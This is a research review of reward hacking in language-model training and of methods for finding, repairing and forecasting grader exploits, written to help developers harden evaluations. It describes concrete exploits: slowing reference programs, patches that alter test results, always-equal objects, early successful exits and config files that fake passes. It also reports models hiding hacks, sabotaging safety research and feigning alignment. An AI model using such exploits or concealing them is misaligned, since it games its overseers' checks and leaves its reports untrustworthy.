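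The researchers let the hacker read the grader's code, which a policy in training normally can't do. This mattered for one exploit on KernelBench, a benchmark that rewards fast programs for graphics processors. The grader compares the speed of a submitted program with that of a reference program, so a hacker can raise its score by slowing down the reference. Hackers without access to the code never tried this in 49 attempts, while hackers with access did it successfully twice. The loop also shared repairs among tasks with the same grader. The final grader for one KernelBench task contained code from repairs to 13 other tasks and none from repairs to that task.

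A small model, Gemini 3 Flash, acted as both hacker and fixer, and stronger models then attacked the repaired grader. Without hints, Gemini 3.1 Pro's attack success rate on a KernelBench task fell from 76% to 0%, and Claude Opus 4.7's fell from 61% to 0%. But the repaired grader also rejected every honest solution from both models. To save time, the researchers had replaced the solver with a fixed reference solution. That solution didn't use a standard function that many honest programs need, so testing against it didn't reveal that the repairs had blocked the function. Another repair brought the honest pass rates back to 98% and 92% without letting the attacks through again.

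On 77 more varied tasks from Terminal-Bench, where a language model did play the solver, the gains were smaller. Gemini 3.1 Pro's attack success rate fell from 39% to 17% without hints, but only from 50% to 39% when the researchers described exploits that people had already documented. The pass rate for honest attempts also fell, from 76% to 65%. A few tasks can't be repaired by improving the tests. One requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but simply deleting the file leaves the same visible state in the container, so the grader can't distinguish the two.

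Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the loop can only repair exploits that its hacker finds. They argue that this matters less when the hacker and the trained policy come from the same generation of models, because both are likely to find the same exploits. This reasoning supports letting a model audit its own training environment, but the paper contains no experiment that tests it.

### Flaws in the design of a whole benchmark

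In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for flaws that affect many tasks at once. Their tool, BenchJack, directs a coding agent through a three-stage audit. The coding agent first maps how the benchmark runs and where the grader handles data that a model can influence. It then searches the code for eight classes of flaw that the researchers derived from past incidents. These classes include poor separation between the grader and the agent being tested, answers that the tested agent can reach, graders that execute or trust its output, and loose text matching. Finally, the coding agent builds an exploit and improves it until it works on as many tasks as possible.

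The researchers confirmed the exploits by running them. Each exploit had to start the benchmark through its official entry point and could use only the information and actions available to a model under evaluation. On 9 of 10 popular benchmarks, these exploits reached near-perfect scores without solving any task. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, the tests run in a container that the submitted patch can modify, so a patch can change the reported outcome of almost every test.

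This is strong evidence for the main flaw in each benchmark, but weaker evidence for BenchJack's reported total of 219 flaws, which includes minor ones. Wang and colleagues note that some may not be exploitable on their own. They also cite OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified as evidence that some tests pass incorrect solutions, but OpenAI reported the opposite problem, tests that reject correct solutions.

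A coding agent then tried to repair the benchmarks. Its patches stopped nearly all the original exploits, but BenchJack found new ones when it audited the patched versions, and only four of the patches reduced the share of hackable tasks by more than half. Three rounds of repair brought the share below 10% on those four benchmarks, and to zero on two of them. The others had problems that patches to the code couldn't remove, such as running the agent and the grader in the same environment. BenchJack both guided the repairs and tested them, so a share of zero doesn't rule out exploits that it missed.

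### Preparing graders for stronger models

Developers would like to use today's models to repair an environment before a more capable model trains in it. The weak-to-strong paper tests whether this is possible using existing models that differ in capability. GPT-5.6 Luna repaired 102 tasks from Terminal-Bench, and three stronger models then attacked the repaired tasks.

The system first moves the grader into a separate sandbox, an isolated environment that the agent can't modify, and copies over only the files the agent was supposed to produce. It then alternates between attack and repair, again using a hacker that can read the grader's code. Each repair has to pass three checks. A reviewer must confirm that the repair hasn't weakened the grader or changed the task, known honest solutions must still pass, and a solver that knows nothing about the repair must be able to complete the task.

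These are the results for Claude Opus 5, as shares of individual attempts:

| State of the grader | Attacks without hints | Attacks with published exploits as hints | Attacks after reading the grader's code | Honest attempts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| In a separate sandbox | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| After the full loop | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

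Separation alone accounted for more than two thirds of the drop from 69.9% to 12.1%. It also made the published exploits so unreliable that attackers with hints did worse than attackers without them. An audit that only replays known exploits could therefore make a grader look safer than it is.

Most tasks still had loopholes after as many as 15 rounds of repair. Attackers who read the code succeeded in 63.1% of attempts, and at least one of three attempts succeeded on 71.6% of tasks. Training differs from both this test and the one without hints, because a policy in training usually can't read the grader but can improve over many thousands of attempts.

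In a further test, the hacker couldn't read the grader's code during the repairs, and 91.2% of later attacks with access to it succeeded, so the repairs had added little to separation. Collecting up to 15 exploits and then making one repair was also less effective than alternating attacks and repairs, as 72.5% of attacks still succeeded even without the checks that protect honest solutions. Removing those checks from the full loop lowered the attack success rate slightly, to 57.5%, but it also lowered the share of honest attempts that passed from 91.2% to 71.2%.

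The researchers also repaired 155 tasks from SETA, a collection of automatically generated tasks that more closely resembles the environments developers produce in bulk for training. The repairs reduced Opus 5's attack success rate without hints from 90.1% to 35.1%. For every benchmark, the language model GPT-5.6 Sol judged whether a passing attack was really a hack. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* leaves the effect of the repairs on reinforcement learning to future work.

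### Attacking a learned reward model

Some graders are reward models rather than programs. A reward model is a neural network that learns from people's choices between pairs of responses and then scores new responses. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker against a reward model instead of prompting a model to attack it.

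The attacker starts as a copy of the model that will later become the policy. It learns by reinforcement learning to earn high scores while evading a second network, the auditor, which reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates whether a response is genuine. The auditor keeps learning from the attacker's new exploits. During policy training, the system reduces the reward for any response the auditor flags as suspect.

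In coding tasks with Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary reinforcement learning produced a policy that gamed the tests in 56.9% of cases, according to GPT-4's classification. With the auditor, the rate was 18.4%, and the policy solved slightly more held-out problems (38.4% against 37.1%). Retraining the reward model on the attacker's outputs instead reduced the rate only to 32.3%.

Because this attacker learns from reward, its exploits should resemble the policy's more closely than those of a prompted model would. The labels are less certain than those in the studies of programmatic graders. The system labels a response an exploit if it scores higher than the response people preferred and its activations differ from those of the rejected response in an unusual direction. An excellent but unfamiliar kind of answer could meet both conditions.

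### Loopholes that attackers miss and models ignore

An attacker's list of loopholes can omit some that models use without being told to cheat. Rajan found exploits for 9 of 112 tasks in DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, by prompting Claude Sonnet 5.5 to attack them. Rajan then examined 1,344 passing patches that five leading models had submitted for the tasks not already repaired or excluded. Model reviewers confirmed that 12 of these patches were wrong. The 12 patches came from eight tasks on which the attacks had established no exploit. The submitting models may simply have made mistakes that the tests didn't catch, but a training algorithm would reward such a mistake just as it rewards a deliberate exploit.

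Rajan found a similar gap in Terminal-Bench-Science, where graders check scientific results such as fitted parameters. An agent with an hour per task and instructions to try several kinds of attack failed to exploit the grader in any of the 61 tasks it finished. Rajan then corrupted the reference solutions' outputs in simple ways, such as by scaling numbers, adding noise or deleting values. Of 40 graders, 5 accepted clearly wrong outputs, and the prompted attacks had exploited none of those weaknesses. Attackers look for shortcuts, so they may overlook a grader that is merely too lenient.

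Models also leave available loopholes unused. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted loopholes in 21 text games and tested 12 models without instructing them to cheat. Because the loopholes were planted, a program could record each use without a judge. The average rate of use, measured over sequences of three games, was 17.2%. For one loophole, a hidden file containing the answer, the rate ranged from 0% to 56.3% across models. GPT-5.4 never read the hidden answers but exploited planted bugs in the games' code in 28% of sequences, so a model's behaviour with one loophole poorly predicted its behaviour with another. Most models also cheated more as the games became harder.

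Roth and colleagues measured finished models, but reinforcement learning could make a rarely used loophole common or leave it unused. None of the studies in which models were told to cheat then trained a policy in the same environments, so they can support claims about which flaws are real, but not about which ones a model would learn to use.

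## Experiments that compare asking a model with training it

Researchers can prompt one copy of a model and train another in the same environment to see how many of the exploits found in training the model could already find when prompted. Liu and colleagues did this in SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems. Thirty-two are real regulations with their later amendments removed, such as airline ticket contracts and the American rules on generic medicines. Another 20 are invented institutions with planted loopholes, and the last 20 retell those in fictional settings such as a magical academy.

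### Sixty attempts with and without training

The policy, Qwen3-30B-A3B, reads the rules and a scoring scheme and writes a plan for earning as many points as possible. The prompt contains no instruction to look for loopholes. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, matches the plan to a list of possible actions, works out their consequences and adds up the points. The policy sees neither the list nor the rules that determine each action's consequences.

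In each iteration, the policy writes six plans. A plan that breaks a rule earns no reward. A valid plan earns 0.5, or 1 if it beats the best score so far, plus up to 1 more for its rank among the valid plans. The algorithm then updates the policy. When a plan succeeds by using a loophole, the system writes a new rule (a patch) to close it and adds the rule to the next prompt. After ten iterations, the policy has written 60 plans.

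Three other methods also use 60 attempts but don't change the model's weights. Best-of-N samples all the plans at once from the untrained model, with no patches. Iterative prompting uses the same growing list of patches as training. Evolutionary search has the model combine and rewrite its highest-scoring plans. The table gives each method's recall, the share of known loopholes that at least one of its plans used.

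| Method | Historical regulations | Invented institutions | Fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Iterative prompting | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

Training found the most loopholes in the historical regulations and had the highest precision (90.85%, against 84.34% for best-of-N). The comparison with iterative prompting best isolates the effect of changing the weights, because both methods work with patches. Training outperformed iterative prompting by 18 percentage points on the historical set, 5 on the invented institutions and 1 on the fictional worlds.

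In the fictional worlds, training found fewer loopholes than 60 independent samples from the untrained model. Liu and colleagues point out that each planted system has one main loophole, so little is left to find after the first success. That could explain why training gains little in these worlds, but it doesn't explain why training found fewer loopholes than sampling did.

Some of these gaps may be noise. When the researchers varied the strength of one regularisation term, recall on the insider-trading rules ranged from 30% to 60% with no clear trend. Averaging over 32 systems removes much of this variation, but a 7.5-point difference between training and best-of-N is only moderate evidence of a real gap. The other two sets contain just 20 systems each.

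### How much the untrained model had already revealed

The averages don't show how many of the loopholes found by training also appeared in the untrained model's samples. If the untrained samples cover 53.75% of the known loopholes and training covers 61.25%, the two share between 15% and 53.75% of the known loopholes. The untrained samples therefore contained between about a quarter and about seven-eighths of what training found. Comparing the two lists loophole by loophole would give the actual figure.

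Part of training's lead is also hard to attribute to training. Recall on the historical set, counting only the first strategy each method discovered, was 44.37% for training and 31.87% for iterative prompting. But both methods use the same model and prompt in the first iteration, so their first discoveries should differ only by chance, unless many came after the weights had begun to change or the two methods selected strategies differently.

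The researchers extended five runs to 100 iterations. The run on airline tickets scored highest at step 0, before any update, and the run on credit cards at step 1. The runs on federal procurement and basketball salary caps peaked at steps 50 and 36. Patches close the most profitable options, so a falling score doesn't mean the policy has stopped finding loopholes. New loopholes kept accumulating in these runs, although many later plans used an old mechanism, reworded to comply with the patches.

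Recall also doesn't measure how much a loophole can raise the score. In a simulation of social-media engagement, iterative prompting never scored more than 720 points, while training reached about 25 times as many. An untrained model might name the right kind of loophole and still give developers little idea of how much a trained policy could gain from it.

An untrained auditor can find more loopholes than a weaker model finds through training. Training four other open-weight models, most of them smaller, recovered between 46.25% and 51.88% of the historical loopholes, less than Qwen3-30B-A3B found without training.

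SocioHack measures how many loopholes a policy can reach when its successful strategies keep being blocked. In ordinary training, developers don't usually close a loophole while the policy is using it, so the policy can settle on the first one that earns reward. The results are therefore more informative about audits than about what a policy would learn in ordinary training.

### Loopholes the model may have read about

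The historical loopholes are public, and Qwen3-30B-A3B's pretraining data may have described both them and the amendments that closed them. In that case, the model would have recalled some of its apparent discoveries from that data. Two details in the study are consistent with this.

The first patches to the rules for generic medicines followed the order of real reforms, beginning with a change enacted in 2003 and then a 2013 court ruling. Later patches resembled bills that Congress hasn't passed. Liu and colleagues present this as rediscovery, but a model that remembered the legal history could produce patches in the same order.

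In three of the 100 cases checked, the model that judged matches credited a plan with using a loophole when the plan actually did what the later amendment required, such as removing pre-ticked consent boxes. These plans came from the first training step, before the system had discovered any loopholes in those environments. The model that wrote them may have memorized the current rules, or it may simply have proposed good practice.

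The fictional worlds were meant to remove familiar context, and the untrained model did better there than on the historical set, so it evidently doesn't need to remember a particular regulation to find a loophole. But the comparison can't show how much memory helped with the historical regulations, because the loopholes planted in the fictional worlds may be easier to find. A better test would use regulations whose loopholes became public only after the model's training data ended.

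A model's memory of known exploits is less of a problem when auditing a coding environment, because recognising a known weakness in a test program helps the developer even if the model could not have worked it out for itself. Memory matters more when researchers use a model's performance on famous cases to estimate how well it would find new ones.

### What the model says when asked directly

Best-of-N is an imperfect substitute for an audit because its prompt asks for points, not loopholes. Liu and colleagues also asked for loopholes directly, but only to measure refusals. When they described the system without its scoring scheme and bluntly told the model to hack the system, the model often refused. It almost never refused the prompts that asked for points, although the resulting plans used loopholes.

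Refusals were more common for the invented institutions than for the fictional versions of the same systems, so realistic wording seems to matter. But the direct prompts differed from the others in both tone and information, so it is hard to tell what caused the refusals. A short list given in response to a blunt question may omit exploits the model knows about.

Asking the policy to criticise its own strategies didn't work well either. On average, it flagged only 37% of the loopholes that training had found. It was more reliable when a strategy contained explicit legal or ethical language, and it often missed strategies that relied on ambiguous procedures or interactions between institutions. The 37% would be more informative alongside the share of harmless plans that the policy flags, since a policy that flags everything would score 100%.

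In another test, the researchers showed the policy model 441 pairs of its own plans. Both plans in a pair were written for the same prompt, but only one had scored points. The model saw each pair in both orders and picked the successful plan 53.7% of the time. Its accuracy was 66.0% when that plan came first and 41.5% when it came second, so it tended to pick whichever plan it read first.

Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the policy wasn't exploiting quirks in the simulator. But training can adapt a policy to a grader's quirks even if the model can't describe them. The result is also discouraging for self-prediction, because a model that can't tell which of two plans will earn points has little basis for predicting which one training would reinforce. The model might have done better if it had seen how the simulator worked.

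### One model as simulator and judge

Gemini 3 Flash scored the plans during training, wrote the patches and later judged which plans matched known loopholes. The researchers report human checks of the matching and of one step in the scoring, but not of the patches. In the matching check, Gemini agreed with human labels on 93 of 100 pairs, which compares well with the 83 on which two human annotators agreed with each other. Annotators also reviewed how the simulator had translated 64 plans into actions, and 89.8% of their labels accepted the translation. For the 46 plans in which the simulator had recorded at least one action, both annotators accepted 74% of the translations.

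Judging errors that affect every method equally would distort the recall figures more than they distort the differences between methods. But training pushes the policy towards plans that Gemini scores highly, and Gemini then judges the results. This could give training an advantage over best-of-N, which does not use Gemini's scores while sampling. Using a different judge, or having people label a sample of plans from each method, would help show how much of any advantage comes from better searching and how much from a closer fit to Gemini's scoring.

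### A trial run in which the model labels its exploits

Developers can use training to audit an environment if they are willing to discard the resulting model. In one proposal, the prompt tells the model to look for unintended exploits, write "CHEAT" and an explanation when it finds one, and then use it. The developers train the model with this prompt and search its outputs for the label. They check whether the labelled exploits are real, repair the environment and repeat the process until no new exploits appear. Then they rerun training with an ordinary prompt.

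The idea is that reinforcement learning will favour exploits anyway, so the prompt should steer it towards a version of the model that reports them. Developers can strengthen the incentive to report by adding reward when a reported exploit is confirmed and subtracting a little for a false alarm. Otherwise, an exploit earns the same reward whether or not the model labels it, and the model may stop labelling exploits as training goes on.

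There is some evidence that permitting models to hack encourages them to disclose it. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, models trained with a prompt that asked for hacking mostly described their exploits openly in their reasoning. When the prompt prohibited hacking, models still learned to hack, but most of them usually hid or disguised it.

The labelling method has barely been tested. The researcher who proposed it reported that it worked in one environment and warned that it might not work in others. It depends on the model reasoning about an exploit before using it. A model can flatter users without thinking of flattery as a strategy, so it may have nothing to label. The method would be especially likely to miss a habit the model had before training, because the model wouldn't need to discover it.

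Exploits are also harder to fix when people provide the reward. A developer can run a suspicious program to see whether it cheats a test, but can't easily stop human raters from liking flattery. The method therefore seems best suited to environments, such as coding tasks, where exploits require deliberate steps and developers can verify them.

### Exploits that a model can find but training doesn't bring out

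A prompt that tells the model to cheat may also reveal exploits that ordinary training would never reinforce. EleutherAI encountered this problem when it tried to produce reward hacking in its coding environment, using mainly the 8B and 14B versions of Qwen 3. Across different exploits, training settings and forms of feedback, hacking increased very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told the model to look for hacks.

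In one run, the gap between the scores from the flawed grader and a secure one grew about a fifth as fast as the reward. This gap overstated the amount of hacking, because some of it came from genuine attempts with bugs that the flawed tests didn't catch. Yet every problem description contained hints from which a model could in principle work out the exploit.

EleutherAI then fine-tuned models on examples of 13 types of exploit and tested them on 13 other types. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35%. Without that request, GPT-OSS 20B used exploits in about 25% of cases, while Qwen's rate fell below 5%. Testing the models only with prompts that requested exploits would therefore have made them look equally risky.

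The difference may explain why Qwen learned slowly in the earlier runs, as EleutherAI suspects. The fine-tuning experiments don't confirm this, because they used other sizes of Qwen and didn't follow up with reinforcement learning.

### Which biases in a judge training discovers

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known loopholes in a language-model grader and recorded which ones training found. Their environment, CHERRL, uses one judge to score an answer against a rubric and another to detect a particular pattern. The reward is

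J_biased = J_unbiased + 0.5b,

where J_unbiased is the first judge's score and b is 1 if the pattern is present and 0 otherwise. Because the researchers record the two parts separately, they can see when the policy begins to earn reward through the pattern without improving its answers.

They trained Qwen3-4B on VerInstruct, a dataset of instruction-following tasks, and on HealthBench, a dataset of health questions. They tested four patterns on each: particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a fixed format. Separately, they told the untrained model to produce each pattern. The table compares its success rate with the training step at which hacking set in.

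| Rewarded pattern | Produced when asked | Onset on VerInstruct | Onset on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 100% | Step 116 | Step 91 |
| Blessing phrases | 98.67% | None | Step 68 |
| Self-praise | 95% | Step 478 | Step 460 |
| Fixed format | 66% | Step 301 | None |

Hacking emerged in six of the eight settings, and the model's ability to produce a pattern on request did not reliably predict which six. On VerInstruct, the model never learned to exploit the blessing phrases during training, although it could produce them almost perfectly on request. It did learn to exploit the fixed format, which it could produce on request only two-thirds of the time. The researchers suggest that the two patterns the model did not discover were too rare in ordinary answers to those tasks, and that it might have discovered them with longer training.

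Timing depended more on whether a pattern already occurred in good answers. Wang and colleagues measured this over the first 60 training steps with an odds ratio, which divides the odds of the pattern in successful answers by its odds in the rest. A ratio above 1 means the pattern is more common in successful answers. On HealthBench, the ratio was 1.02 for blessing phrases, which the model exploited earliest, and 0.57 for self-praise, which it exploited last. On both datasets, exploitation began earlier for patterns with higher ratios.

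One possible reason is that updates reinforce everything in a successful answer, including phrases that didn't contribute to its success. A pattern that often appears in good answers can therefore become more common before the policy starts to rely on it for reward. Such a pattern might never receive a "CHEAT" label, because the model needn't reason about it.

Ability mattered more once hacking had begun. Most patterns then spread quickly, but on VerInstruct the fixed format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers. Increasing or reducing the bonus for the pattern hardly changed this pace.

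The evidence comes from one small model and six successful runs, so the link between the odds ratio and the onset needs more testing. It is consistent with Deng and colleagues' finding, from 325 coding runs, that a model's initial rate of hacking doesn't determine the onset on its own. In CHERRL, the model only had to produce a pattern that the researchers described, and wasn't asked to guess the judge's bias. Even this easier test didn't reveal what training would find.

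### Whether naming exploits plants them

Asking a model to list exploits doesn't change its weights. The list can influence training only if it later enters the policy's prompts or training data, for example when developers reuse audit transcripts. Several experiments have deliberately given models information about exploits.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic told a model about exploits before training it with reinforcement learning. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* follows their design and describes two ways of informing the model. One is to explain three exploits in the system prompt, the general instructions that precede each task. The exploits are an object that compares as equal to anything, a command that ends the test process early with a success code, and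 a configuration file that makes failed tests appear to pass. The other is synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains the model on invented documents that present chosen facts as true. The model then undergoes reinforcement learning on coding tasks.

The Anthropic experiment mainly examined what happens after a model learns to hack. Golechha, Black and Bloom summarise the central result in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Models that learned to hack in Anthropic's production environments also became misaligned more broadly, for instance by sabotaging safety research and pretending to share their developers' aims. Using a prompt during training that presented hacking as acceptable largely prevented this broader misalignment. Because the researchers had told the models about the exploits beforehand, these results can't show whether the models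 would have found them unaided.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, provide a more direct comparison. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as an acceptable way to help developers find flaws. They then trained both this model and the original with reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The model trained on the documents learned to hack faster and more reliably, and it was hacking in nearly every run after 10 to 15 steps.

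This is good evidence that documents about exploits can speed up hacking, but it doesn't isolate the effect of naming the exploits. The documents also praised hacking, and both models received hints about the exploits in their prompts. The incorrect tests made hacking even easier to learn, because honest solutions failed and couldn't compete with exploits for reward. Runs that learned to hack ended at a hacking rate of about 100% with or without the documents, so the documents mainly affected how quickly and reliably runs learned to hack.

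The researchers had hoped that a model taught by the documents to see hacking as acceptable would stay well behaved in other situations after learning to hack. The model did speak more favourably of hacking, but after reinforcement learning it was more misaligned than hacking models that hadn't seen the documents. Its runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined measure of misalignment, against 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

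Training a model on documents that condemn reward hacking doesn't necessarily prevent it from hacking. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* trained four models on documents that described the testing environment and called reward hacking misaligned. It then trained them for 500 steps on difficult programming problems, with a prompt that didn't mention hacking. All four learned to hack. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B mostly ended the test process early, while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mostly used the configuration file. The Qwen models also learned to write the expected test outputs into their programs, which wasn't one of the three exploits under study.

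The researchers also trained versions with only the documents or only the reinforcement learning. When other agents received code from these versions as examples, they copied almost no hacks. This suggests that the documents and the reinforcement learning worked together, but the evidence is indirect because the experiment measured how hacking spread to other agents, not how often the original models hacked.

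However, models can learn to hack without such documents. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov obtained reward hacking from reinforcement learning alone in Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B. Keeping a list of exploits from the policy can therefore keep a forecast fair, but the policy can still use those exploits until the environment is repaired.

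## Forecasts from a model's samples and internal states

Researchers can also forecast reward hacking without asking a model to predict its own behavior. They can count how often an exploit appears in the model's ordinary output, estimate the probability of exploits too rare to count, or measure how well the model understands exploits as training proceeds. So far, all these methods have required researchers to know which exploits to look for.

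### How often the behaviour occurs before training

The simplest predictor is the share of a model's outputs that already contain the rewarded behaviour. For Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), researchers at the company, which hosts training runs for others, asked Llama 3.2 1B, a small open-weight model, to write a story about an ancient forest. They secretly rewarded stories that contained a particular word. The total reward was

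(1 − w) × visible + w × hidden,

where the visible part scores the stated task, the hidden part records whether the word is present, and w is the weight of the hidden part. The prompt never mentioned the word. Each run lasted 100 steps with a batch size of 128.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Steps until half the stories contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
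| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

Words that were more common at the start spread sooner. Above a starting frequency of about 1%, each doubling of that frequency made a word spread three to five steps earlier. "Tuesday" had reached 47.7% of stories by step 100 and was still rising, so Prime Intellect concluded that rare hacks "aren't impossible, just slow".

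The order of the rarest words is less certain than it looks in the table. Their percentages match one, two and three appearances in 640 samples. If the researchers drew 640 samples, the true frequency of "Tuesday" could be anywhere from about 0.004% to 0.9%.

Reinforcement learning can also make rare behaviour rarer. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied text puzzles in which a key usually opens a chest, but a few chests have a changed lock that only a hammer opens. They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games, which let them control how often the models had seen a player switch to the hammer in time. When the switch made up at most 1 in 232 decisions after two failures, none of 90 reinforcement-learning runs learned it. Reinforcement learning reinforced the key, which worked on most chests, and cut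 the small probability that the starting model gave to the hammer by a quarter to a half.

The best predictor of whether a run learned the switch was the expected number of groups with at least one attempt that switched and won. If an attempt at a given problem does this with probability q, a group of N attempts includes at least one with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N. The expected number is the sum of these probabilities over all the groups in a run. Across 400 runs, one in ten learned the switch when the expected number was about 10, half when it was about 35, and nine in ten when it was about 80.

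Counting groups gives a different forecast from counting attempts. With 102,400 total attempts, 9 of 10 runs learned the switch when the attempts were split into groups of 4, but only 1 of 10 did with groups of 256. For a fixed number of attempts, larger groups cover fewer problems. If an action can succeed on only 20 of 400 problems, it can succeed in at most 20 groups, however many attempts each group contains.

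A longer run also raises the count of successful groups. When Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues gave runs four or eight times the original budget, 15 of 20 learned a switch that no run had learned before, compared with the 15.1 predicted from the count. The threshold of 35 applies only to their puzzles and training recipe. A lower learning rate required two to three times as many successful groups. Their largest model had only 85 million parameters.

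If each step of Prime Intellect's runs used 128 stories, "Tuesday" would have appeared only about 20 times in a whole run at its starting rate, yet it spread. Those runs repeated a single prompt and rewarded the word in any story. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also found that models learned the switch more often than the count predicted when runs repeated the same problems. A rare exploit may therefore spread more easily in a narrow environment than in a varied one, where it works only occasionally and honest methods earn most of the reward.

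Prime Intellect tested the effect of competition directly, using a writing task with several constraints and "silver" as the hidden word. The prompts and the hidden reward were identical across runs, so the word's starting frequency couldn't explain any differences. "Silver" reached half of the outputs in 38 steps when the visible reward required the model to meet every constraint, which it almost never did. Reaching that level took 47 steps when only the easiest constraint counted, which the model met from the start, and 77 steps when the reward averaged seven constraints and the model could steadily improve.

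Adding rules to the task description to exclude the exploit didn't help either. The researchers banned words containing the letter "v", which should have excluded "silver". The rule made the visible task harder, and hacking increased. Telling the model not to write about metals also made the takeoff earlier, at step 41 instead of step 64. Prime Intellect gives one figure per condition, so variation between runs may account for some of these differences.

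One apparent warning sign, the peak in the hidden reward's variance, gives no advance warning of takeoff, which Prime Intellect defines as the point where half the outputs contain the word. The peak came within two steps of takeoff. This is true almost by definition, because the variance of any yes-or-no outcome is largest when its probability is one half.

A count from one model may also be a poor guide to another model in the same family. In *Countdown-Code*, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, while the 7-billion-parameter version needed supervised fine-tuning first. The larger model then hacked more, peaking at about 96% compared with 60% for the smaller one. The larger model hacked by rewriting the function that checked its answer, while the smaller one changed the problem's target number to match an expression it could produce.

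### Simulating the training run

Deng and colleagues built a simulator that combines a model's starting behaviour with the training recipe. In their main environment, the prompt mentions that `run_tests()` will evaluate the solution but doesn't show the function. The model can define its own version, which the grader then runs.

For each task, the simulator starts with the model's chances of solving it honestly, hacking it, or doing neither, measured from 1,024 samples. At each step, it uses these chances to draw a batch of outcomes and scores each outcome against others from the same task, as GRPO does. It then adjusts the chances on all tasks, because learning to hack one task can make hacking more likely on another. The strength of these effects is estimated from real training runs. Repeating the simulation gives a range of likely onset times.

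The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict the median onset under eight training recipes for a 4-billion-parameter model. Its predictions were off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs of each recipe. The simulator also ranked the recipes better, with a correlation of 0.85 compared with 0.67 for the real runs.

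One of the eight recipes had an error of exactly zero under both methods, as would happen if hacking never became dominant in any run. Without that recipe, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%. A cautious developer would want to know the earliest fifth of onset times, but the simulator had almost no advantage in predicting them. It needs little compute, however. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, while a single run of the larger model took about 49.

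The forecasts were accurate enough to guide training. The researchers used them to choose four task orders, and in real runs the onset came 96.6% later on average than under four standard orders.

The simulator also identified tasks from which hacking was especially likely to spread to other tasks. In a second environment, where the prompt showed the test examples, ordinary wrong programs that passed those examples were fairly common at first. Programs with hard-coded answers were much rarer, but they eventually dominated. Training may therefore amplify a rewarded mistake that isn't the most common one in the model's samples.

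This approach can forecast when a known exploit will take over, but it can't reveal a new one. It requires a detector for the exploit and earlier runs in which a model learned the exploit in the same environment.

### Estimating exploits too rare to count

When an exploit is too rare for ordinary sampling to find, researchers can use importance sampling, which means sampling from a source that produces the exploit more often and correcting for the difference. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) applied this technique to models with one to four layers and to outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. It outperformed both ordinary sampling and extrapolation from the models' internal activations. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* instead alters a larger model's activations to make harmful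 answers more common, and can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

EleutherAI used importance sampling to look for early signs of reward hacking. It assumed that a reasoning model is most likely to exploit a task by first reasoning about how to exploit it. The researchers therefore supplied the first few words of such reasoning, let the model continue, and recorded whether it produced an exploit. They then corrected for how unlikely the model would have been to begin that way by itself. For one task, the estimate is

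p̂ = (1/m) Σ Eᵢ × p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ),

where m is the number of attempts and yᵢ is the opening supplied in attempt i. Eᵢ is 1 if the attempt ends in a successful exploit and 0 otherwise. The probability of the opening is p(yᵢ) under the model being studied and q(yᵢ) under the source that supplied it. If the source produces an opening one time in ten and the model would produce it one time in a million, each resulting exploit counts as 0.00001 of an exploit. Averaging over tasks gives the estimated rate for a type of exploit.

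In theory, the estimate is right on average, but only if the samples include the openings that most often lead to exploits in the model's own output. If the source rarely produces those openings, almost every estimate will be too low.

To obtain natural openings, EleutherAI fine-tuned a copy of GPT-OSS 20B, called the "donor", on coding questions paired with exploits, with no reasoning in between. When the researchers then let the donor reason before answering, it still produced exploits in about 34% of cases, and its reasoning usually revealed the intention. They took the openings from this reasoning, which they expected to stay close in style to the original model's because fine-tuning had not directly trained it.

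Openings from the donor worked better than the alternatives. With five-word openings at the earliest checkpoint, the studied model produced exploits in 4.1% of attempts when the donor wrote the openings and in 0.5% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote them. Openings from a Qwen-family donor led to exploits in 3.8% of attempts, but GPT-OSS 20B was far less likely to have written those openings itself.

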